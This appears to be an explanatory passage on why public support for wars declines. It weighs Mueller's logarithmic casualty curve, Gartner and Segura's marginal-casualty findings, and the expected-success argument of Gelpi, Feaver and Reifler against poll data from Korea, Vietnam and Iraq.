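# How public support for war erodes: casualties, expected success, perceived stakes and war weariness

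## What support for a war means and how it is measured

Public support for a war tends to be high at the start and lower later on. The usual explanation is that as deaths mount, more people decide the war isn't worth the lives lost. John Mueller, an American political scientist, gave this idea its modern form in 1971 with a study of opinion during the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and scholars have argued about it ever since. Mounting deaths may well reduce support, but showing that they do requires a measure of support that means the same thing from year to year, and a way to separate the effect of the deaths from everything else that happens during a long war.

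*War support* is the share of a public that backs a war on a stated poll question. The definition includes the question because two questions in a single American poll have produced results 15 points apart. *Resolve* is the willingness to accept further losses rather than concede. Someone who thinks a war was a blunder may still want to see it through, so support can fall a long way before resolve does.

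In military usage, *casualties* are the dead, wounded and missing, and Mueller counted them that way. Many later researchers count only deaths. In the Korean War, US forces recorded about 36,600 deaths and about 103,000 non-fatal wounds, so including the wounded nearly quadruples the total. *Casualty sensitivity* is how much support falls for a given rise in casualties. Its extreme form is *casualty phobia*, in which almost any deaths end support.

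*Casualty tolerance* is the number of deaths a person says they would accept and still support the war. Averages of it can be very misleading. In the late 1990s, the political scientists Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi asked Americans how many US deaths they would accept to keep Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction. A minority of enormous answers pulled the mean up to about 30,000. The median was 500 and the most common answer was 100, as the international relations scholar Louis Klarevas pointed out in *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*, a 2006 exchange of letters with Gelpi and Reifler.

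*War weariness* is a loss of resolve caused by a war's length and accumulated burdens, including burdens other than deaths. People who are weary of one war may still support another. *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey 2025) found that Americans grew weary of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq but were still willing to send troops elsewhere, depending on the case.

Support often rises early in a war because of a *rally effect*, a short-lived increase in support for a leader or a war at the start of a crisis. Scholars still disagree about when rallies happen, as Seo and Horiuchi (2022) note in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*. For example, when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, the polling company Gallup recorded a jump in President George W. Bush's job approval from 58% to 71%. Later Gallup polls showed that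 almost all of the gain had disappeared. Rallies make declines in support harder to measure, because a series of polls that begins at the peak of a rally will show a fall whether or not many soldiers die.

### Korea, Vietnam and Iraq

The United States entered the Korean War in the summer of 1950, after North Korea invaded the South. China joined the fighting that autumn, and an armistice ended it in July 1953. In Vietnam, President Lyndon Johnson began the major build-up of ground troops in March 1965. The communist Tet Offensive shook American confidence in early 1968, and a ceasefire began in January 1973. The invasion of Iraq toppled Saddam Hussein's government within weeks, but an insurgency kept US troops there until December 2011.

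For all three wars, Gallup asked whether the United States had made a mistake in getting involved. In the table, "no, not a mistake" counts as support.

| War | US military deaths | Support at first reading | Lowest support during the war | Time until a majority said "mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 36,574 | 65% (August 1950) | 35% (February–March 1952) | about 1 year 8 months |
| Vietnam | 58,220 | 60% (August–September 1965) | 28% (May 1971) | about 3 years 5 months |
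| Iraq | 4,493 | 75% (March 2003) | 36% (April 2008) | about 1 year 3 months |

The totals for Korea and Vietnam come from DeBruyne (2017), in *American War and Military Operations Casualties*, and include deaths from accidents and illness. The figure of 54,246 sometimes given for Korea counts US military deaths worldwide during the war years. The Vietnam count keeps growing slightly as veterans die of old wounds, and the latest death in the National Archives' *Vietnam War U.S. Military Fatal Casualty Statistics* dates from May 2006. For Iraq, the Department of Defense's *Casualty Status* (2025) lists 4,419 military deaths through August 2010 and another 74 by the end of 2011. More than a fifth had non-hostile causes.

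The opinion figures also need care because the polls differ in timing and wording. Gallup's *American Public Opinion and Iraq* gives the first reading for each war, but these readings come from different stages. The Iraq poll was taken within days of the invasion, in the middle of the rally in public support, while the Vietnam poll was taken about five months into the build-up. For Korea, the question changed partway through the war from a mistake in "deciding to defend Korea" to a mistake in "going into the war in Korea", so the new wording may explain some of the fall in support.

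Wars can also rank differently depending on whether one tracks support or opposition. Gallup's *Opposition to Iraq War Reaches New High* (2008) reported that 63% of Americans called the Iraq war a mistake, a record for a war still under way and two points above the highest reading for Vietnam. But support was lower for Vietnam, at 28% compared with 36% for Iraq, because 11% of people had no opinion about Vietnam in 1971, while almost everyone had one about Iraq by 2008.

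No fixed number of deaths turns Americans against a war, so if deaths drive opinion, they do so in combination with something else. A majority first called the Iraq war a mistake in June 2004, when around 800 US troops had died there. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the share calling the war a mistake had reached 61% by late April, according to a poll in The Daily Beast's *Trump Finally Manages to Find His Vietnam*.

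### The questions and why their answers differ

Besides asking whether a war was a mistake, pollsters commonly ask whether it was worth it, whether people approve of the president's handling of it, and whether troops should stay or come home. A Gallup review gathered several such results on Iraq from four days in June 2006, as the US death toll there passed 2,500.

| What pollsters asked, 9–12 June 2006 | For the war | Against the war |
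|---|---|---|
| Was sending troops a mistake? (Gallup) | 46% | 51% |
| Was removing Saddam Hussein worth the US military casualties and the financial cost? (NBC News/Wall Street Journal) | 40% | 52% |
| Was the result worth the loss of American life and other costs? (CBS News) | 33% | 62% |
| Should troops stay until Iraq is a stable democracy, or leave as soon as possible? (CBS News) | 48% stay | 46% leave |
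| Which of four plans for the troops do you prefer? (Gallup) | 48% stay as long as needed, or send more | 49% leave at once or within 12 months |

Poll results differ partly because of what the wording of the question brings to mind. Mentioning costs lowers support, and Eichenberg found the same effect in American polls from 1981 to 2005 that asked about using force before a war had begun. Support rises when the question mentions a benefit. For example, an NBC and Wall Street Journal poll that named the fall of Saddam Hussein found support seven points higher than a CBS poll that named only "the result".

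The effect of question wording is clearer in polls on the Korean War. In December 1950, 39% of Americans told Gallup that the war was not a mistake. The National Opinion Research Center, an academic survey organisation, asked instead whether it had been right to send troops "to stop the Communist invasion of South Korea", and 55% said yes. That wording raised support by about 15 points on average, according to the extract from Mueller's article in Janda's *Multiple Regression & Log Transformations*. Combining results from the two questions into one trend without adjusting for this difference could show a collapse in support that never happened or hide a real one.

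Other differences reflect real differences of opinion. The "mistake" and "worth it" questions concern a decision already taken, while the stay-or-leave question concerns what to do next. In the CBS poll, 33% called the war worth its costs but 48% wanted the troops to stay. If both questions went to the whole sample, at least 15% of respondents wanted the troops to stay without saying that the war had been worth it. In Gallup's poll, 51% called the war a mistake but only 17% wanted to leave immediately. Afghanistan shows the reverse pattern. As Maxey notes, only a minority ever called that war a mistake, yet 62% approved when President Joe Biden announced a full withdrawal in 2021. The long-running "mistake" series is therefore a poor guide to whether a public is ready to withdraw.

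Approval of the president's handling of a war is even harder to interpret, because someone who disapproves may want the president to pull out or to fight harder. In mid-2006, between 30% and 35% of Americans approved of the president's handling of the Iraq war, while 50% wanted to keep troops there until the situation had stabilised and 47% wanted them home as soon as possible.

*Success Matters* (Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver 2006) measured support for the war less directly, using Bush's overall job approval. Klarevas objected that Hurricane Katrina and the price of petrol also affect approval. Gelpi and Reifler replied that overall approval had a correlation of 0.95 with approval of Bush's handling of Iraq, and of 0.90 with the belief that the war was worth it. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three numbers were drifting down from a wartime high, and any two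 series that drift the same way will correlate strongly. Gelpi and Reifler's better argument was the practical one that pollsters asked the approval question regularly and in the same words, which they did not do with most questions about the war.

People who say a war was "not worth it" can hold different opinions. One person may have thought the war wrong from the start, while another supported it until the deaths mounted. Reifler and colleagues linked Americans' tolerance for deaths in Iraq to whether they believed the war was right and whether they thought it was likely to succeed. People can come to doubt either for reasons that have little to do with the number of dead. Treating every "not worth it" answer as a response to the death toll could therefore overstate how many people turned against the war because of the deaths.

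Asking people why they oppose a war would only partly reveal what turned them against it. The share of Americans who called the Iraq war a mistake rose from 23% in March 2003 to 54% in June 2004, so many of its later critics had accepted it at first. Deaths in the war may have contributed to this change even among those who would give another reason.

### Deaths and the passage of time

Even if researchers asked one good question every month, it would still be hard to isolate the effect of casualties on support. *Cumulative casualties*, the total since the war began, can only rise. If support is lower at the end of a war than at the beginning, it will correlate with cumulative casualties, but it will correlate just as well with other things that increase over time, such as money spent, broken official promises, or the president's age. Time is a *confounder* here, meaning that it is related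 to both the supposed cause and the supposed effect and can make them look connected when they are not.

Mueller remarked that almost any steadily rising quantity would fit his polls reasonably well. He therefore compared Korea, where casualties mounted within months, with Vietnam, where they mounted over years. Support fell quickly in Korea and slowly in Vietnam, but the two declines look much alike when plotted against casualties on a suitable scale. This is a good argument, and stronger than any that one war could supply, but it rests on two cases.

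Support also recovers at times, which the cumulative death toll cannot explain because it only rises. The share of Americans who told Gallup that the Korean War was a mistake fell from 51% in early 1952 to 36% in January 1953, after Dwight Eisenhower had won the presidency. For Iraq, the share fell from 54% in July 2004 to 38% in early September, just after the Republican convention. American soldiers continued to die in both periods. Both drops are far larger than the margin of error, which is about three points for a sample of 1,000 and more for the half-samples that Gallup sometimes used.

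Sidman and Norpoth (2012), in *Fighting to win*, tried to separate the effects of deaths and time statistically. The standard question covers barely half the months of the Korean War and barely a third of those in Vietnam. To fill the gaps, they added polls with other wordings, adjusted where necessary, and used Kalman filtering, a method that can estimate a relationship over time even when some months have no data.

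For Korea, a simple regression in Mueller's style linked each tenfold rise in American combat deaths to a fall of about 20 points in support. Allowing for the resemblance between each month's opinion and the last month's made the estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Adding markers for Eisenhower's election and China's entry into the war eliminated the estimated effect of deaths, and China's entry alone accounted for a drop of about 22 points. The timing favours this version, because the deaths-only equation put support at 52% in September 1950 and 47% in December, when the actual figures were 63% and 39%. For Vietnam, adding markers for the Tet Offensive and Richard Nixon's election cut the estimated effect of a tenfold rise in deaths from nearly 10 points to under 4, and the statistical evidence for the remaining effect was weak.

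Sidman and Norpoth's estimates are too imprecise to establish their conclusion that deaths did not affect morale in Korea. The margin of error on their final estimate for Korea includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one from the simple regression. With only 27 monthly readings, and with China's entry changing the war partway through them, nobody can tell which is right. Chinese troops also killed a great many Americans, so attributing the whole drop in morale to China's entry may remove part of the effect of deaths that the model was meant to test.

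Another way around the problem is to count *marginal casualties*, those from a recent period such as the last few months, because this number can fall as well as rise. In *War, casualties, and public opinion*, Gartner and Segura argued that a cumulative national total does not capture these recent losses, and found that marginal casualties help to explain opinion when losses are accelerating. But marginal casualties also follow trends. In Korea they spiked early and then receded, and in Vietnam they climbed until 1969 and then declined each year, so they too can coincide with some other slow change in how the war was going.

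## How support falls as the death toll rises

Korea and Vietnam look alike in Mueller's study because he measured casualties on a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps stand for equal multiples. The step from 100 casualties to 1,000 is as long as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. On this scale support fell in roughly a straight line in both wars, and Mueller described each line with an equation:

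support = a − b × log₁₀(casualties)

Support is the percentage of the public that backs the war, and casualties are the total since the war began. The log₁₀ of a number is the power to which 10 is raised to get it, such as 3 for 1,000 and 4 for 10,000. The constant a sets the height of the line, and b is the number of points that support loses each time total casualties grow tenfold. In his 1973 book, Mueller put b at about 15 for both wars and found similar values of a. *John Mueller's "War, Presidents and Public Opinion"* (Miller 2007), a critical blog post, quotes the passage at length.

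Mueller counted the dead, wounded and missing together. With b at 15, support falls 15 points as casualties rise from 1,000 to 10,000, and another 15 as they rise from 10,000 to 100,000. Any doubling lowers support by about 4.5 points, because log₁₀ of 2 is about 0.3, whether the total goes from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 50,000 to 100,000. The table below uses 120 for a, a round number for illustration.

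| Total casualties so far | Support | Cost of the next 1,000 casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 4.5 points |
| 10,000 | 60% | 0.6 points |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0.06 points |

The constant a is the support the equation predicts at a single casualty. Here that is 120%, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe wars that have already caused a fair number of casualties.

Counting only deaths instead of all casualties mostly changes the intercept, a. If casualties are always four times deaths, for example, switching to deaths shifts every logarithm by the same amount, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Researchers who count deaths can therefore compare their slopes with Mueller's, as long as the ratio of wounded to dead stays fairly steady during the war.

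### Who leaves first

Mueller explained the curve by dividing the public into groups that stop supporting a war at different points. According to Bahador and Walker's summary in *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?* (2012–13), people with serious misgivings withdraw their support as soon as casualties begin to mount. Some of them backed the war only because of the rally at its start. Those who remain are more committed and get used to the news, so support steadies. Their support starts to fall only when losses reach the tens of thousands. Mueller's *The Iraq Syndrome* (2005) described the same sequence in Iraq, where reluctant supporters dropped away quickly and the decline slowed as it reached more committed supporters.

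The account becomes exact if we assume that each supporter has a limit, a number of casualties beyond which they stop backing the war. A slope of 15 then means that 15% of the public has a limit between 1,000 and 10,000 casualties, and another 15% has one between 10,000 and 100,000. Answers to survey questions about casualty tolerance do span a range this wide. In Feaver and Gelpi's survey about Iraq, 46% of respondents would accept more than 500 US deaths and 25% would accept more than 5,000, according to Klarevas. Support therefore drops 21 points for a tenfold rise in deaths, somewhat more steeply than in Mueller's curve. The respondents were guessing about a war that had not happened, so the resemblance is suggestive at best.

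The same curve would appear if nobody had a fixed limit and everyone grew less sensitive to each further loss. Mueller's polls cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they show how many people backed the war each month but not who had changed their minds. The difference matters for predicting support late in a war, because a hard core of remaining supporters may barely react to a new shock, while people who have grown used to a certain level of loss might react strongly to something unfamiliar.

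The value of a also seems to differ from war to war. Early in 1944, after two years of fighting, 77% of Americans polled by Gallup said they would not come to feel that entering the Second World War had been a mistake. For the 1991 Gulf War, Mueller (2000), in *Public Opinion as a Constraint on U.S. Foreign Policy*, judged from polls that the public might have tolerated 1,000 to 2,000 American battle deaths, far fewer than in Korea or Vietnam. He attributed such differences to how much people valued each venture. By 2005 he had also remarked that support for the Iraq war had fallen much faster, casualty for casualty, than support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam. Miller took this as a sign that Americans were judging the Iraq war by something besides casualties. At the least, it means that nobody can predict support for a new war from the curve for Korea and Vietnam.

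### What a running total misses

Gartner and Segura objected in 1998 that the logarithm of total casualties inevitably rises over time, treats very different wars as alike, and underestimates turning points. The first problem affects any running total. The other two concern what Mueller's curve leaves out even if casualties do drive opinion.

A single curve predicts the same support for a war after 10,000 casualties, whether they occur over two months or three years. Mueller thought this was about right because his slopes for Korea and Vietnam were so close, but he had only about 25 polls for each war. With the larger set that Sidman and Norpoth assembled, the simple regression showed support falling by about 20 points for each tenfold increase in deaths in Korea and about 10 points in Vietnam. A doubling of deaths would then lower support by about six points in Korea and three in Vietnam.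 The common curve therefore looks partly like an accident of the polls Mueller had.

The curve fit poorly at turning points in Vietnam. The simple regression predicted that support would fall from 59% in November 1964 to 51% in January 1966, but in the polls it rose from 47% to 57%. Between January 1968 and September 1969, a period that began with the Tet Offensive, the regression predicted a fall of three points, from 41% to 38%, but support in the polls fell 15 points, from 47% to 32%. Sidman and Norpoth estimate that Tet reduced support by about three points at once and 14 in the long run. Just before the offensive, support was the same as it had been three years earlier, before the large-scale American intervention, despite the deaths in between.

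These misses show that the running total of casualties is a poor guide to when support will fall. Casualties may still have mattered, because a smooth curve will always miss sudden changes and Tet killed many Americans.

Gartner and Segura proposed considering marginal casualties, meaning recent losses, as well as the total. Bahador and Walker report that Gartner and Segura combined monthly data from Korea and Vietnam and compared casualties in the last 120 days with those in the 120 days before. Marginal casualties predicted opposition better than the total did when losses were rising, but the total predicted it better when losses were falling. Gartner and Segura reasoned that a few quieter months will not win back people who already think the losses are too high.

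Recent losses could matter this much because people use them to guess how many casualties the whole war will bring. Suppose a war has caused 1,000 casualties, is adding 100 a month, and will probably last two more years. A sensible forecast of the final total is 3,400. If the next month brings 300 casualties and people expect that rate to continue, the forecast jumps to 8,200. Mueller's curve reflects only the rise from 1,000 to 1,300, which lowers support by less than two points, but someone who looks ahead now expects more than twice as many casualties as they did a month earlier.

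Sidman and Norpoth think Gartner and Segura's results are no more reliable than Mueller's. Marginal casualties also drift over time, and statistical checks that ignore the gaps in the polls cannot rule out that casualties and opinion merely drifted in the same direction.

### Experiments on casualty trends

An experiment can avoid this problem because the researcher decides what each person learns about casualties, which separates the effect of casualties from the effect of time. *The Multiple Effects of Casualties on Public Support for War* (Gartner, 2008) reports six experiments with almost 3,000 people in total. Three concerned the war in Iraq, and two of those used nationally representative samples. The other three concerned invented military interventions and used a panel design, in which the same people answer more than once. Gartner analysed the answers partly with hazard models, which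 can estimate how long a person keeps supporting an intervention.

Higher recent casualties reduced support, and so did a rising trend. The effect of a bad month also depended on the months before it. UC Davis' summary of the research, *War Casualties and the Presidential Election*, explains that people use the trend to interpret the latest figure. A month with 100 deaths can look like progress after a month with 200 and like a disaster after a month with 20. Mueller's equation can't account for this because it uses total deaths, which are the same regardless of the order in which they occur.

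The experiments are the best evidence that people can respond to trends, but weaker evidence that they do so during a real war, when few citizens see the monthly figures in order. The figures that do reach the public may be late or confusing. Casey (2010), in *Casualty reporting and domestic support for war*, points out that the military decides when to release casualty figures and to whom, and that politicians may then dispute how the government has handled them.

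Gartner and Segura (2021), in *Conflict Dynamics across Space and Time*, returned to Korea and Vietnam with casualties broken down by date and by the home towns of the dead and wounded. These figures explained opinion better than the logged national total, but they worked best early in a war and less well later, when people had settled on the toll they expected. This finding brought Gartner and Segura closer to Mueller, who also found that early losses do the most damage to support. Mueller's explanation is that reluctant supporters drop their support first, while Gartner and Segura argue that people learn more from early losses.

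### The tests on Iraq

Researchers had several national polls for almost every month of the Iraq war, far more regular data than they had for Korea or Vietnam, but they still reached different conclusions.

In July 2004, when roughly 900 Americans had died in Iraq, Eichenberg and Stoll (2004), in *The Political Fortunes of War*, estimated that Bush's job approval had dropped by just over one point for every 100 American deaths, and that the war had lowered it by more than 10 points in total. A constant rate assumes that each death lowers approval by the same amount. Two years later, Eichenberg, Stoll and Lebo (2006), in *War President*, fitted a fuller model that allowed for the economy, the usual decline in a president's popularity, and rallies such as the one after the capture of Baghdad. Deaths in Iraq still lowered approval, but the model implied that further deaths would lower it only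 slightly. It also implied that Bush's approval was unlikely to make a lasting recovery while deaths continued.

Bahador and Walker compared monthly averages of support for the war itself, drawn from 439 polls between March 2003 and December 2008, with the total number of American deaths. Support fell from 72% to 35% over the period. It had reached 49% by May 2004, so the first 820 deaths accompanied a loss of 23 points and the next 3,400 a loss of 14. Their regression linked each one-unit rise in the logarithm of total deaths to a loss of 17.2 points. One unit must mean a tenfold rise in deaths, because a natural logarithm would imply a fall about twice as large as the real one. The slope is therefore close to Mueller's.

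A curve this steep early on can also explain why a straight line seemed adequate in 2004. A slope of 17.2 implies a drop of about five points for the 100 deaths after the first 100, less than one point for the 100 after the 900th, and about 0.2 points for the 100 after the 4,000th. An average of one or two points per 100 deaths would fit a short stretch of the war well enough, but it would badly exaggerate the effect of later deaths. But approval of a president and support for a war are different measures, so the numbers need not match exactly.

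Neither marginal deaths nor sharp monthly increases in deaths had a clear effect on support in Bahador and Walker's main models. They found no consistent reaction to round numbers, although the 1,000th death had a significant effect on its own. Klarevas had argued that disapproval of Bush's handling of the war jumped as each milestone approached, most of all at 500. In Bahador and Walker's monthly averages, support rose from 59% to 63% in the month after the 500th death, then dropped to 54% in March 2004. The drop followed a month with only 20 American deaths, the fewest until 2008. Bahador and Walker suggest that the growing insurgency had ended hopes that the capture of Saddam Hussein would settle the war.

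Bahador and Walker then repeated Gartner and Segura's 120-day test and found the same pattern. Recent deaths lowered support when losses were rising, total deaths lowered it when losses were falling, and the reverse pairing had no significant effect. They nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because two standard measures of fit, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, seemed to favour the reverse pairing. This appears to be a mistake. Lower values mean a better fit, and Gartner and Segura's version scores lower on both, with 317.6 against 324.0 on the Akaike criterion and 337.2 against 343.6 on the Bayesian. The Iraq polls therefore support the 1998 finding more strongly than Bahador and Walker concluded. They don't show that it fits better than Mueller's simple curve, because the models cover different numbers of months and their scores are not comparable.

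### Why the results conflict

Researchers disagree partly because they measure recent losses differently. Gartner and Segura add up losses over four months. Bahador and Walker's main models use a single month, which they describe in one place as a count of deaths and in another as the percentage change from the month before. Percentages can be misleading when the numbers are small. American deaths in Iraq rose by 160% in March 2004, from 20 to 52, and again by 160% in April, from 52 to 135, though the increase was 32 deaths in March and 83 in April. Also, if the public responds more to several months of heavy losses than to a single bad month, the effect would appear in a four-month measure but not in a monthly one.

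American losses were also lower and steadier in Iraq than in Korea and Vietnam. In the deadliest month 137 Americans died, and in most months between 30 and 110 did. Bahador and Walker suggest that losses on this pattern did not provoke the reactions people had to the earlier wars. If monthly deaths barely vary, a regression is unlikely to detect their effect on support, even if a real surge in deaths would have had an effect.

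The choice of period probably matters most. More than half of the rise in the logged death toll between March 2003 and December 2008 came in the first 12 months, when the total went from 65 to 605. The rally at the start of the war was also fading then. Bahador and Walker allowed for the war's length, but they counted it in days, which can only capture a steady decline. A rally that fades quickly and then stops fading has almost the same shape as a logarithmic curve. Some of the 17 points they attribute to each tenfold rise in deaths may therefore be due to the rally fading.

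Results also depend on whether researchers allow the effect of deaths to change during a war. In their reply to Klarevas, Gelpi and Reifler noted that their regression with Feaver also used the logarithm of total deaths. They had found that deaths lowered Bush's approval in some phases of the war but not in others, depending on expected success. A single estimate for the whole war would average over these differences.

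### A steady trickle and a sudden surge

The two accounts give very different predictions for wars with equal losses. Suppose a war has caused 2,000 casualties over four months, at 500 a month, and 60% of the public supports it. Another 6,000 casualties follow over the next year, either at the same 500 a month (the trickle) or at 1,500 a month for four months, followed by eight months with none (the surge).

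For Mueller's curve, b is 15. For a simple rule based only on recent losses, suppose support drops two points for every extra 1,000 casualties in the last four months. That rate is invented, so the direction of the changes matters more than their size.

| | Support at the start | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickle, Mueller's curve | 60% | 55% | 51% |
| Surge, Mueller's curve | 60% | 51% | 51% |
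| Trickle, recent losses only | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Surge, recent losses only | 60% | 52% | 64% |

On Mueller's curve, support ends the year at 51% in both wars, but it gets there sooner in the surge. The trickle lowers support by about 1.5 points in its first month and 0.4 in its twelfth. Under the rule based on recent losses, the trickle doesn't lower support any further, because losses are the same in every four-month period. The surge lowers support a lot, but support recovers once the fighting dies down. Under Gartner and Segura's own version, support would stay at around 52% instead of recovering, because it depends on total deaths once losses fall.

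Some evidence from Iraq fits their version. American deaths fell from 126 in May 2007 to between 13 and 52 a month in 2008, yet support stayed between 33% and 40%. A rule based only on recent losses would have predicted a clear recovery. But Mueller's curve underestimates the falls in support around the three deadliest months, April 2004, November 2004 and May 2007. From the month before each to the month after, support fell by five, seven and four points, while Bahador and Walker's slope implies falls of about two, one and half a point. However, support rose by five points around January 2005, which was almost as deadly but ended with Iraq's first democratic election in decades.

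American deaths in Iraq came closest to a steady rate in 2005 and 2006, averaging about 70 a month in both years. Support for the war was 44% in December 2004, 46% in December 2005 and 39% in December 2006. Bahador and Walker's slope implies a loss of six points over the two years, close to the actual five. But support fell only in the second year, when violence escalated and commentators began to warn of civil war, so the deaths may have contributed less to the fall than the match suggests.

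## Expected success and the willingness to accept deaths

Gelpi, Feaver and Jason Reifler argue that people will accept even a large number of deaths as long as they expect their side to win, and that deaths erode support mainly once people doubt that it will. They use this argument to explain why support for the Iraq war fell in 2006 but not in 2005. They made the case with evidence from Iraq and expanded it in a 2009 book, *Paying the Human Costs of War*.

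Gelpi, Reifler and Feaver explain in *Iraq the Vote* (2007) that the idea grew out of earlier work in which Feaver and Gelpi divided the American public into four groups. Solid hawks, roughly 30–35% of the public, will support almost any military mission, and solid doves, 10–30%, will oppose almost any. Another 15–20% are casualty phobic. The remaining 15–40% are "defeat phobic", meaning they tolerate mounting deaths in a war they expect to win but turn against one that looks lost. The ranges are wide because the size of each group depends on the mission. Hawks and doves rarely change their minds and the casualty phobic stop supporting a war early, so in a long war most later changes in support should come from the defeat phobic.

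*Expected success* is a person's belief about whether their side will eventually achieve its aims, as distinct from their view of how the war is going now. In April 2006, 58% of Americans told CBS News that efforts to bring stability to Iraq were going badly. Two months later, 54% told the same pollster that Iraq would eventually become a stable democracy. Someone who holds both views expects a hard war that ends well. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler argue that the long-range forecast governs how many deaths people will accept, and that a bad month matters only if it changes that forecast.

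### Three phases of one war

In their first test, Reifler and colleagues compared President George W. Bush's weekly job approval from January 2003 to November 2004 with the logarithm of total American deaths, controlling for the economy and some other influences. When they assumed that deaths had the same effect throughout, the regression accounted for 53% of the variation in approval (R² = 0.53). Letting the effect differ between three phases of the war raised R² to 0.83.

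| Phase | Effect of logged deaths on approval | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Major combat (to 1 May 2003) | +2.26 | Approval rose as deaths mounted |
| Occupation (to late June 2004) | −9.34 | Approval fell steadily as deaths mounted |
| After the transfer of sovereignty to an Iraqi government | About zero | Approval hovered around 50% while deaths continued at the same rate |

Reifler and colleagues argue that Americans rallied behind Bush in the first phase, even as soldiers were dying, because they expected to win. They lost confidence when the insurgency began, the argument goes, and stopped reacting to further deaths once an Iraqi government had taken over. In their reply to Klarevas, Gelpi and Reifler extended the analysis into the summer of 2005. Deaths still had no effect around the Iraqi elections that January, but they began to lower approval again in the spring, in a year of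 setbacks that Bush himself acknowledged.

The improvement in fit is large, but the regression contains no measure of expected success. It uses the phases of the war as a proxy, and other things also changed from phase to phase. The rally at the start of the war coincided with major combat and faded during the occupation, when inspectors also failed to find the weapons that had justified the invasion. The last phase coincided with a presidential election campaign and had too few deaths for a good test. The total rose from about 900 in July 2004 to just over 1,100 by the end of October, a small increase on a logarithmic scale. Even if deaths had been as damaging as during the occupation, approval would have dropped by two points at most, and the campaign could easily have hidden that.

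The expected-success argument can also be made to fit almost any result. If deaths reduce support in one season but not in the next, an analyst can always find good or bad news to explain the difference. Testing the argument requires a measure of what people expected at the time.

### How many deaths people said they would accept

Gelpi and colleagues took that measure from surveys. In the last one, between 21 October and 1 November 2004, they questioned 1,125 members of an online panel whom a survey company had recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. Respondents rated on four-point scales how much they approved of Bush's decision to use force against Iraq and, "regardless of whether you think that the President did the right thing", how likely the United States was to succeed there.

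To measure casualty tolerance, the researchers first told respondents that about 1,000 US troops had died in Iraq. They then asked whether, if no more Americans died, respondents would support continuing the war until a new Iraqi government could take over. Anyone who said yes heard the question again with a total of up to 1,500 deaths, then 5,000, then 50,000.

| Highest total US deaths the respondent would accept | Share |
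|---|---|
| Opposed continuing even with no more deaths | 23.0% |
| About 1,000 (no more deaths) | 23.7% |
| 1,500 | 20.3% |
| 5,000 | 17.2% |
| 50,000 | 15.9% |

About 53% would accept at least 1,500 deaths, some 500 more than had already occurred. Some respondents, chosen at random, were also told a corresponding number of wounded, up to 300,000 for 50,000 deaths. This made no difference to their answers, which suggests that surveys lose little by asking only about deaths. Answers at the highest figure probably don't show how many deaths people would really tolerate. Accepting 50,000 deaths in Iraq, close to the American total in Vietnam, may just be a way to express complete support.

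The number of deaths people would accept depended on both of their beliefs about the war. Reifler and colleagues estimated the chance that a person would accept 1,500 deaths for each of the four extreme combinations of these beliefs.

| | Success unlikely | Success likely |
|---|---|---|
| The war was wrong | 20% | 50% |
| The war was right | 23% | Over 90% |

Among people who expected the United States to win in Iraq, tolerance for deaths depended heavily on whether they thought the war was right, because that determined what victory would be worth. Their view of the cause had little effect if they thought the war was lost, since more deaths would then achieve nothing. Expecting success raised tolerance even among people who thought the invasion was wrong, some of whom presumably felt that the United States, having damaged Iraq, should stay to repair it.

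Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one belief depends on the other. *Iraq the Vote* gives the numbers behind it. Let R stand for belief that the war was right and S for expected success, each scored from 0 to 3. In the simplest version of the model, which also allows for party, the two beliefs contribute

0.06R + 0.51S + 0.29(R × S)

to the log odds of accepting more deaths. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

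For someone who strongly disapproves of the war, R is 0, so the last term is 0. Each step up the success scale adds 0.51, which multiplies the odds of accepting more deaths by about 1.7. For someone who strongly approves, R is 3, so each step adds 0.51 plus 0.87 and multiplies the odds by about four. When S is 0, each step up the rightness scale adds only 0.06, which barely changes the odds. These coefficients, applied to the 20% in the table's first cell, give 23%, 54% and 95% for the other three cells, close to the published estimates.

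The extreme cells make the two beliefs look easier to separate than they are. Most people who thought the war was right also expected to win it, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.66. Gelpi and colleagues also reported a simpler version that splits each scale in half.

| Beliefs about the war | Share of respondents | Chance of accepting 1,500 or more deaths | Chance of voting for Bush |
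|---|---|---|---|
| Right, success likely | 49% | 89% | 83% |
| Right, success unlikely | 8% | 34% | 53% |
| Wrong, success likely | 15% | 40% | 26% |
| Wrong, success unlikely | 29% | 21% | 13% |

There is strong evidence that expecting a war to succeed and believing it was right both go with greater tolerance for deaths, but weaker evidence about which belief matters more. That comparison depends mostly on the two middle rows, which cover less than a quarter of the sample, roughly 80 people in one row and 160 in the other. The gap between them is only six points, too small to settle the question. A version of the model without the interaction gives clearer evidence for success, with a coefficient almost twice as large as the one for rightness.

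The ranking was reversed for the vote. People who thought the war right but bound to fail were twice as likely to vote for Bush as people who thought it wrong but winnable. This makes sense, since voters are partly judging past decisions. But this result also weakens the analysis of weekly approval. If people judged Bush mainly by whether the invasion had been right, his approval was a poor measure of the effects of expected success.

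### Which belief comes first

All of this assumes that people form a view of the war's prospects and then decide how many deaths to accept. But people might instead say that a war will succeed because they already support it or the president who started it. They would score high on both expected success and casualty tolerance, and a regression would link the two even if neither influenced the other.

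Adam Berinsky, a political scientist who studies wartime opinion, made this objection in a 2005 paper that the polling blog Mystery Pollster (2005) discussed. He described perceived success as "another measure of support for war", which he said people pick up largely from their party's leaders. He had found that many Americans did not know the most basic facts about the Second World War during it, or about the war in Iraq, and people who know so little are unlikely to have worked out a forecast of whether a war will succeed. He and James Druckman made a similar case in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2007 against the argument of Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler.

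David Moore of Gallup was also sceptical, partly because answers about success depended on how pollsters defined it. In one survey the share of Americans confident of success in Iraq ranged from 37% to 64%, depending on the definition. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler left the word undefined in their main question. Moore and Berinsky thought people would answer such a vague question based on their general feelings about the war.

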